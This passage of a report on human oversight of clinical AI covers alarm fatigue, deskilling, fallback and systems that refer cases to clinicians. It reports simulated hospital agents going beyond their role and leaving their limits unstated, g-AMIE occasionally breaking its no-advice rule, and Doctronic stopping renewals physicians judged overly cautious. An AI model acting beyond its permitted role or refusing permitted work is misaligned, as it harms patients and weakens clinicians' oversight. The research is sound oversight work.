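All five conditions have to hold at the same time. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the failures probably cluster, because a short-staffed night makes it harder to notice, to respond and to find out what has happened. The chance that all five hold would then be higher than 59% on most nights and much lower on the worst nights.

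People who mostly watch a system have difficulty noticing problems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a screen where little happened for more than about half an hour. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research across several fields, warns that people whose job is reduced to clicking buttons become complacent and lose track of the situation.

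Hospital staff often get too many signals. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies in which emergency nurses faced an average of 150 to 200 alarms a shift, 72% to 99% of them false. On a 12-hour shift, that is an alarm every four or five minutes. A request to take over from an AI system would have to stand out among these alarms.

One response to overreliance is to change the screen so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 participants in which such designs reduced overreliance compared with simpler explanations of the AI's advice. Participants liked the more demanding designs less, and on a ward the extra thought would take staff time.

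The second premise, that there is time to take over, holds for only some tasks. A radiologist who takes over a routine X-ray may have until the afternoon, whereas a nurse who takes over the noradrenaline pump has minutes. Software can give people more time by holding a safe state, such as keeping a pump at its last rate. Liu and colleagues add that fallback procedures have to work when the person best able to help is busy elsewhere. They suggest that teams rehearse difficult cases to find out whether they all go to the same specialist. A team that relies on one specialist may look well coordinated but struggle when two cases arrive together.

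### An experiment with correct and misleading predictions

In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published an experiment on what nurses do when an AI prediction is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each assessed ten patients in a simulated remote-monitoring job and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. The cases were historical, according to TDAI's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025).

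Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. They worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI notes that marked the relevant data, and the prediction and notes together.

More accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, participants did much worse than they would have without the AI, with performance falling by more than 100%. The university does not define the scale, so the 100% figure could mean that errors more than doubled or that participants became more worried about the wrong patients than the right ones.

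The participants had the information they needed to catch the error. They could see the vital signs, and in some cases the AI's own notes did not support its prediction. Rayo said the notes had little effect because the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed them. This is evidence against the common remedy of adding an explanation and expecting the clinician to spot the mistake.

If predictions are right in 95% of cases, where they improve performance by 55%, and badly wrong in the other 5%, where they worsen it by 100%, performance still improves by 47% on average. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that average gains can mask rare but severe failures. They want developers to test people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

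The best reply to the experiment is that, on the same invented figures, a hospital that switched off the predictions would lose the improvement in 19 cases out of 20. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done in the twentieth case, which a rating of concern does not measure. Most participants were students, and none was treating a real patient or could ask a colleague for a second opinion. Experienced nurses on a ward might be better at resisting a wrong prediction, but they would have less time to study the chart.

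Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which inaccurate diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate at reading chest X-rays, whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem may therefore be seeing a confident answer first. If so, it would help for clinicians to record their own view before seeing the AI's, an order Liu and colleagues recommend for training.

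Even a clinician who questions the advice can't always tell whether it is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that sepsis resuscitation may have no agreed right answer, and that developers build some systems to improve on normal practice. An unusual dose could therefore be a better treatment or a dangerous one, and the software may not explain it.

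### Whether skill survives

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas of medicine where researchers have measured how well clinicians perform when the AI is off. The endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, roughly one patient in 17 left with an undetected adenoma that the same endoscopists would have found before AI was introduced.

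In The Hospitalist, the researchers say that each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They take this as a sign that highly skilled people can be affected. But a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three anyway, so chance could have produced some of the difference between centres.

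Outside experts disagreed about how strong the study's evidence was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon called it the first real-world evidence that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was more cautious in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saying that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. The review mentions time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The mix of patients could matter a good deal, because if endoscopists tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer.

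A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

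| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was statistically significant. After removal, neither group differed clearly from where it had started. But the confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to tell much about them individually. The inexperienced group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

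Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that may reconcile the two studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a handover, because the person who takes over when software fails was probably using it shortly before.

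Hospitals can maintain staff skills through regular practice without the AI. The University of York project recommended training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that less experienced workers periodically do tasks unaided. Based on the Norwegian figures, patients of experienced endoscopists would lose nothing from unaided practice, because the software did not help those endoscopists. Among patients of inexperienced endoscopists, about eight in every 100 would miss a detection that the AI would have made possible. Practice on simulators or recorded examinations would avoid these missed detections, if the skills carry over to real patients.

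### Authority, and the work that comes with it

Liu and colleagues observe that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody is allowed to pause the system or redirect a case. In the Nevada sepsis case that Scientific American reported, a nurse refused to give fluids. If no doctor had overheard him, he might have had to choose between the protocol and his own judgement.

It can also be unclear who has authority over what. In *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, all of whom used AI triage, monitoring or similar tools. One theme was that the boundaries of the nurse's role had blurred. The nurses also saw a need for skill in judging AI output and handling equipment emergencies. Because the interviews record only the nurses' experiences, they cannot show whether the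 uncertainty delayed care.

A hospital can satisfy this premise more easily than the others, by putting in writing that the nurse in charge may stop the system without permission. However, whoever stops a system usually has to take over its work. If a nurse switches off an assistant that answers 40 patient messages an hour, she has to answer them herself. She may reasonably leave it running, even if she doubts it, because she can't keep up with the messages. She can therefore use her authority only if the hospital has also arranged who will do the work.

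### Fallback when every ward needs it at once

Even a reliable system will sometimes be unavailable. The emergency nursing review cites studies in which automated systems were available 92% to 99.7% of the time. Over a year of continuous use, that means between 26 hours and 29 days without the system.

If failures are scattered, a few spare staff can cover them. Suppose 20 wards each lose their AI assistant for one night a month, on different nights. One or two extra nurses would be enough on most nights. If all 20 assistants run on the same server and it fails, every ward loses its assistant on the same night, and the hospital needs 20 extra nurses.

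On 19 July 2024, a single faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals in several countries postponed non-urgent care, and many general practices in England went back to paper after losing access to their appointment and records system. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

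Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used scans of internet-facing services to estimate how many US hospitals the outage disrupted. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, about a third. The scans cannot show what happened on the wards or whether patients were harmed, and some of the disruption may have had other causes.

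The outage is useful evidence about fallback, although it was not a failure of clinical AI. Hospitals coped partly by reducing demand, since they could not suddenly find more staff. They cannot do this for patients who are already deteriorating on the ward. Staff could also go back to paper because they knew how to do the work without the computer. A paper form will not replace an AI system that has been doing the interpretation as well as the record-keeping for several years.

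A hospital can test its fallback by switching a system off on a quiet afternoon, with extra staff standing by, and timing how long each ward takes to resume the work without it. Wards will take longer on a busy, short-staffed night, but the test will at least show whether the telephone list is out of date.

### 120 simulated agents in growing difficulty

In the cases so far, a person watches the software or takes over when it stops. An agent that carries out several steps must itself detect when it needs a person and request one. Bai and colleagues simulated this for 12 healthcare tasks drawn from the accounts of people in healthcare. Five were from an emergency department, such as registering patients and delivering supplies. Three were from long-term rehabilitation, and four, including overnight monitoring, were from a sleep clinic.

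Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played the agent. Each attempted every task five times, for 120 runs in total. Every run had three rounds of difficulty, called light, medium and heavy. Each round combined a technical fault, news from or about the person the agent was helping, and an operational problem such as missing staff or a growing queue. The model kept the whole conversation, so unsolved problems carried over to the next round.

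In one registration task, for example, a single attempt to synchronise data failed, and the agent planned to try again. By the second round, the patient had a bleeding hand and the fault had spread. The agent asked clinical staff to assess the wound and reported the fault to technical support.

After each round, the model wrote a plan of action and a separate assessment of the situation. The researchers then coded what the plans contained.

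| Plans, out of 120 | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sought human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Completing the task depended on a human | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| The agent asked for an urgent human response | 0 | 61 | 102 |
| The plan stated the agent's own limit | 8 | 19 | 34 |

In the heavy round, 88 tasks could not be completed without a person, but only 34 plans stated something that the agent itself could not do. At least 54 of the 88 plans therefore left this out. Such statements were more common in the assessments (62 of 120), but staff would act on the plan.

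Under the strict coding, a plan that said a clinician was needed did not count unless it linked this to something the agent was unable to do. Even a broader code, which also included limits on the agent's permission and decisions it left to qualified staff, applied to only 44 of the heavy-round plans, barely more than a third.

Many of the requests for help were also vague. All 120 heavy-round plans included a request for human support, but only 62 directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. In 86 plans, the request went to at least two functions, such as nursing and technical support. In a hospital, several people might respond to the same request, or nobody might respond.

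Some agents went beyond their role when help was slow, including in 49 plans in the heavy round. In an earlier round, a registration agent told the patient with the bleeding hand to press on the bandage and keep the hand raised. That is ordinary first aid and may have been the best thing to do. The researchers recorded whether such behaviour occurred but did not judge whether it was appropriate.

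Bai and colleagues also had the models complete a standard workload questionnaire after each round. The average score rose from 29 to 66 out of 100, but none of the action plans mentioned strain on the agent. The researchers treat the scores as structured output and do not claim that the models felt anything. A rising score might still be an early sign of trouble, like the rising dose in the noradrenaline example, but nobody has shown that it predicts failure.

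The simulation cannot show how often real agents would need human help. The researchers wrote each round to raise the stakes and remove options, so some of the shift towards human help follows from the design. Turning to a person may also be the right behaviour, since an agent that kept trying alone could have done more harm. The models produced only text and operated no hospital software. No nurse received a request, so the study has no response times and cannot show whether help would have arrived when an agent told a distressed resident that a nurse was on the way. One researcher assigned all the codes after discussing difficult cases with two other AI models, and a second researcher reviewed them, which is weaker than two people coding independently.

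The design is a less plausible explanation for the missing recipients than for the rise in dependence. Naming a role in a plan takes only a few words, and developers could require it. For example, they could block any request for help that lacks a recipient, a task and a deadline, and check whether someone accepts each request that goes through.

### How little researchers have measured in live care

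Evidence from wards and clinics is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed reports published up to 10 September 2026 and included 28. They counted a system as agentic if it took several actions towards a goal, changed course in response to information it found along the way, and used an outside tool, changed its environment or handed over work as the situation required. The systems in 13 reports met all three criteria, those in 11 failed at least one, and four reports were unclear.

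Only two of the 13 studies evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. The robotics studies involved neither nurses nor patients. In the patient-facing clinical workflows, professionals kept the authority to decide, but El Arab and colleagues caution that placing a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that the nurse's review was informed, timely or able to control the risk.

Most outcomes concerned technical performance, communication, ease of use or the efficiency of one component. The reports did not establish a lasting benefit to patients or a lower nursing workload over the whole episode of care. A system that saves a nurse 10 minutes of questions but adds 12 minutes of checking and correction leaves her less available to take over anything else. El Arab and colleagues also found no empirical study of who is accountable for an error or how a patient obtains redress.

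The review covers only English-language journal articles, not preprints, so it would miss a hospital's internal trials. Several of the reports may also describe the same system. Even so, nurses are most likely to receive an agent's request for help at night, and the published record contains two live evaluations of agents working with them.

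## What happened where clinical AI was built to stop and refer

Evidence from live care is easier to find for systems that do one narrow task and stop at a written limit. Most of them run in outpatient clinics or online, where patients can usually wait a day or travel, so their results apply only partly to a hospital ward at night.

| System | Setting | Written limit | Who receives the case |
|---|---|---|---|
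| IDx-DR | Primary care clinics, United States | No result if the photographs of the eye are too poor | An eye specialist |
| Google's retinal screening tool | Clinics, Thailand | No result if the photograph is too poor | An eye specialist, often in another town |
| ChestLink | Tested on X-rays from Danish hospitals | Reports only X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence | A radiologist |
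| g-AMIE | Simulated online consultations | No individual medical advice | A primary care physician |
| AI Consult | Clinics, Nairobi | A red warning requires a review before the visit goes on | The clinician already treating the patient |
| Doctronic | Online service, Utah | Renews only listed drugs, and stops at unclear cases | A physician |
| ChatGPT Health | Consumer service | Should send emergencies to urgent care | The user, who has to act on the advice |

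### Retinal photographs in American and Thai clinics

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician reading the image. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or gives no result if the photographs are too poor. Its labelling also excludes some patients, including pregnant women and people who have had laser treatment in the eye.

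*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested diabetic retinopathy software at ten primary care sites. Of 852 people with a usable reference diagnosis, 819 got a result from the software. The other 4% or so got no result because their images fell below its quality limit. Among those who got a result, the software detected 87% of people with more than mild retinopathy.

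The trial did not measure whether people referred by the software then saw a specialist. A later trial did, in 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic had it, whereas only 22% of those given usual care, who were sent elsewhere for an eye examination, went within six months. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 then saw an eye specialist, which is much better than usual care, but the other nine did not complete the referral.

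*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on the use of Google's tool in 11 Thai clinics, where conditions were worse. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, and the developers had set a strict standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers.

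The percentage of patients with at least one rejected photograph depends on whether a patient's photographs tended to be rejected together. If each patient had two photographs and the rejections were independent, it would be 38%. If both photographs usually failed together, it would be closer to 21%.

Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, sometimes far away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip to be wasted. The quality check worked as its designers intended, but it left patients with extra travel and lost wages.

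Google later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images and the patient's record before deciding who needed to travel. The AI's limit on which images it would assess stayed the same, but specialists could now settle these cases remotely. In a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), 2,412 of 7,651 patients (32%) needed a referral. That total combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how much of the specialists' extra work came from the AI rejecting images.

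Hospitals also have to decide where in the workflow software should stop. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 clinical stakeholders about software that would check chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It cites studies in which up to 3% of tubes ended up in the airways, with complications in up to 40% of those cases. Rejecting a blurred X-ray while the radiographer was still at the bedside would delay the check by a few minutes, but rejecting it two hours later could leave the patient unfed until somebody repeated the X-ray. The study informed a design and reports no results from use.

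### Chest X-ray software that reports only normal images

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested AI software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software could have reported 120 of the X-rays, or 8%, without a radiologist. It wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, one of which showed a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had missed more abnormalities than the software did, although radiologists may deliberately leave minor findings out of routine reports.

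At a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, the software would report about 16 and leave the other 184. A limit this cautious was safe in the test but would save little work. In a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues measured how much more work a looser limit would save. A threshold that caught 99.9% of X-rays with notable findings cleared about a quarter of those without, and one that caught 98% cleared just over half.

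Both studies used stored X-rays, as the CoDoC tests did, so no patient waited longer or shorter for a radiologist.

### A history-taking system that leaves advice to a physician

Google researchers built g-AMIE to question patients by text and then hand the case to a primary care physician. It is not allowed to give individual medical advice. The physician receives its summary, proposed diagnosis and draft message to the patient, and can edit them before anything is sent.

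*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a test with 60 scenarios and actors playing patients. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians took histories under the same rule as g-AMIE. g-AMIE broke the rule in a few consultations, never more than once in each consultation. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well, but the physicians often gave several pieces of advice in one consultation.

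Physicians normally advise patients as they talk, and nobody had trained these physicians to hold back, so the result does not mean they were careless. It does show that software can keep to a limit on its authority that runs against clinicians' habits. An automated rater's scores favoured g-AMIE more strongly than the human raters' scores did on this measure, so a developer who relied on automated checks alone might overestimate how well the software keeps to the limit.

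g-AMIE refers every case to a physician by design, so a clinic using it could take no more patients than its physicians can review. The study did not test this because it had no queue of waiting patients. The limit on individual advice would need an exception for emergencies, because "call an ambulance now" is individual advice and cannot wait for a physician's approval.

### Graded warnings at Penda Health

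Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, first tried fixed decision trees for some common conditions, but these could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw. Its later tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the tool's three color-coded responses: green means no action is needed, yellow is advisory, and red requires the clinician to review the warning before proceeding.

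The clinician in the room keeps the case and the authority to decide. That clinician already knows the patient when the warning arrives, which avoids the hardest part of a handover.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians saw the warnings, while for others the software ran silently. Physicians who reviewed a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings. In that group, the share of visits whose last check was still red fell from 35–40% to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the silent group.

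Fewer red results could mean that care improved, or that clinicians wrote their notes to avoid red results. The physicians' review is evidence that care improved, though it used the same notes. Patients' reports are weaker evidence. In the AI group, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped write the study.

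One visit in five still ended with a red warning, so either clinicians disagreed with many of the warnings or they lacked the tests, drugs or time to act on them. If most of the warnings were wrong, the developers should raise the threshold for red, but if clinicians had no test to order, Penda would need to provide one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot has the most detailed public limits of any of these systems. The state allows selected companies to test AI services that its licensing laws would otherwise restrict. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. Doctronic may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs that the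 software may renew and excludes controlled substances.

The patient first proves their identity, usually with an official ID and a selfie, according to Medical Economics (2026). They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the photo against records from Surescripts, an American network that records dispensed prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, symptoms, allergies and other drugs.

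| What the software finds | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| The drug is not on the list | No renewal |
| It cannot confirm the patient's identity or read the prescription | No renewal, and an email address for technical support |
| Surescripts shows a newer dose or schedule | A Utah-licensed provider takes the case |
| Answers conflict, the case is complex, or the drug may be causing harm | A physician takes the case |
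| The patient or pharmacist asks for a physician | A physician takes the case |

In the second row, the system abstains without deferring to a clinician. Someone with two blood pressure tablets left and a smudged label gets an email address, and no clinician learns that they are about to run out. The escalation protocol sets no deadline for the cases that do go to a physician.

Physicians check the software's own decisions in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review each renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract names the agreement rate between physicians and software as a benchmark but doesn't say how high it must be.

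News accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on a 10% sample of renewals in the second phase, whereas the contract has physicians check every renewal at that stage.

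Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months, all from the first phase. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| Software recommends renewal, and only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Software recommends renewal, and neither physician agrees | 22 |
| Software stops, and a physician agrees | 193 |
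| Software stops, and a physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

The headline agreement rate of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so this could raise the figure but not lower it. The first physician alone agreed 91% of the time. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has begun an independent one. The sample was small, and if the contract's count applies, the first phase covers at most 250 patients.

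The 22 cases matter most for the later phases, when the patient may have taken the drug for days before the renewal is reviewed. In the first phase, a physician can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after seeing the overly cautious stops, the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce the 87 but might also increase the 22. Human Progress reposted a summary in which the reviewers welcomed the caution and said they were not rushing to reduce it.

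Even if the software stops as often in the third phase, physicians would handle only about a third of all requests. They would take the 280 cases where it stopped and check 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals. Physicians now review every request, so the pilot has not yet tested whether patients are safe with less review.

According to the same summary, patients whose renewals the software stopped got a telehealth appointment. The reported results do not include how long they waited, how many attended, or how many ran out of medicine. This gap is likely to continue, because the contract's reporting clause requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of that results from a renewal but does not mention harm from a refusal.

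About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Where software and physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

### The disputed exclusions in Utah

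The drug list is the easiest limit for software to check, but the list itself can still be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list in the contract includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself says that kidney function is relevant to metformin, and that Surescripts does not reliably supply some test results, including thyroid tests.

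A full medical record, unlike Surescripts, can show that a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription. The office considered stopping every renewal when Doctronic could get neither that record nor a telehealth visit. It rejected this rule partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the rule could exclude people the pilot is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free visit, and note why any decline.

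This compromise is reasonable for low-risk drugs, and those reasons would be useful data, but it is less convincing for drugs whose safe dose depends on a recent blood test. The office recognised this for some of them. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of three anti-clotting drugs. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

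The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every decision in the first phase.

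That answer was sound for the first phase but does not justify the later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as the pilot proceeds. The office gives a better reply in its memorandum, where it points out that busy clinics already approve renewals with little review and that Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills from dispensing records. It concedes, though, that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history.

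Utah kept the pilot and dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October it approved three more pilots. Nolla Health's software prescribes from eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and at least 10% a month after that. August AI renews prescriptions for stable adults, and its checks include screening for suicidal thoughts (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)). Expect Fitness plans pelvic floor exercises. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human review, so the state can first check whether physicians have found too many errors.

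### Consumer chatbots and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It answers health questions from the public and, in the United States, can connect to a user's medical records. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 40 million American adults use it for health advice each day.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the tool sends people to the right level of care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

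The tool did well on the two middle levels of urgency. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency responses and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent ones. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives figures of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. Some summaries treat these as error rates, but they are almost certainly the shares the tool got right, since each adds up to 100% with the matching AAFP figure.

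The AI recognised strokes and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) but underestimated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure. For some emergencies it suggested an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Someone who is slowly running out of breath may still sound well, and so may not fit the usual description of an emergency as a person with a drooping face does.

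Playing down the symptoms made less urgent advice more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If a case had a 10% chance of overly relaxed advice, this odds ratio would raise it to about 57%. Patients often play down symptoms because they are afraid or do not want to bother anyone, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice.

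The tool also shows people a message directing them to crisis support when they mention suicide. In the test, the message sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. A hospital that counted only how often the message appeared could therefore see a high count and wrongly conclude that it was reaching the people who needed it.

The 52% does not measure how often real users get bad advice. The researchers chose cases that were difficult to sort, and 16 versions of one case provide much less information than 16 different emergencies. A worried user in a real conversation might also add details or ask again. But nobody in the test had to act on the advice, and some users who are correctly told to go to hospital will stay at home.

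### Limits on image quality, authority and urgency

Image quality is the easiest of these limits to enforce and test because software can check whether a photograph is sharp without knowing what disease it shows. A developer can measure the rejection rate before launch, but the rate depends on local conditions such as lighting. Somebody also has to deal with the rejected cases, as the Thai patients found.

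The limits on the AI's authority are also clear, but they protect patients only if reviewers have time to disagree with it. Neither the Utah figures nor the g-AMIE test shows how overloaded reviewers perform.

A rule that the model must refer urgent cases depends on the model recognising the emergency, so a single mistake can both produce the wrong advice and prevent the referral. Fixed rules can help with some emergencies. For example, a chatbot could send anyone who reports blue lips to emergency care, whatever else it concludes. But these rules will miss people who describe the same problem in unexpected words. Developers should therefore test such a system on emergencies with subtle or unusual symptoms as well as on textbook strokes.

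The records have gaps in different places.

| System | How often the limit applied | What followed for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 4% of people in the 2018 trial got no result | In the trial of young people, 16 of 25 with an abnormal result saw a specialist |
| Thai screening tool | 21% of images | Beede and colleagues give no count of completed specialist visits |
| ChestLink | 92% of X-rays left for radiologists | None, because the X-rays were old |
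| g-AMIE | Every case | None, because the patients were actors |
| AI Consult | About 20% of visits ended with a red warning | No clear difference in how patients felt |
| Doctronic | 28% of requests | An appointment, with no reported attendance or outcome |
| ChatGPT Health | 48% of emergency responses had the right urgency | None, because the cases were written |

Missed follow-up can cause more unnoticed harm than the software's errors. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have serious eye disease. It refers 21% of people because their photographs are too poor for the software to assess, the same share as images rejected in Thailand. The software catches 87% of disease in the rest, and 64% of those referred see a specialist, as in the trial of young people. If disease is equally common among those with poor photographs, the clinic refers about 45 of the 50, but only 29 see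 a specialist. The software misses five people, and another 16 are correctly referred but don't see a specialist. These figures come from different countries and age groups, so the example is only illustrative, but a clinic could calculate its own by recording which referred patients were seen.

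## Whether limits fixed in advance can stay correct

Utah has already changed one of Doctronic's limits by dropping two drugs from the list its software may renew. Such changes are hard to avoid because people write limits based on what they know about the patients, staff and software at the time.

Specialists in safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use, want hospitals to write down, test and enforce limits. Resilience engineers answer that nobody knows exactly where accidents begin, that this boundary moves, and that staff sometimes keep patients safe by departing from a rule. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, found the same split in research published since 1986 on workplace safety rules. One school treats rules as fixed limits and violations as bad behaviour to suppress. The other treats rules as something experts build and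 adapt on the spot, and sees skill in adapting them as a large part of competence.

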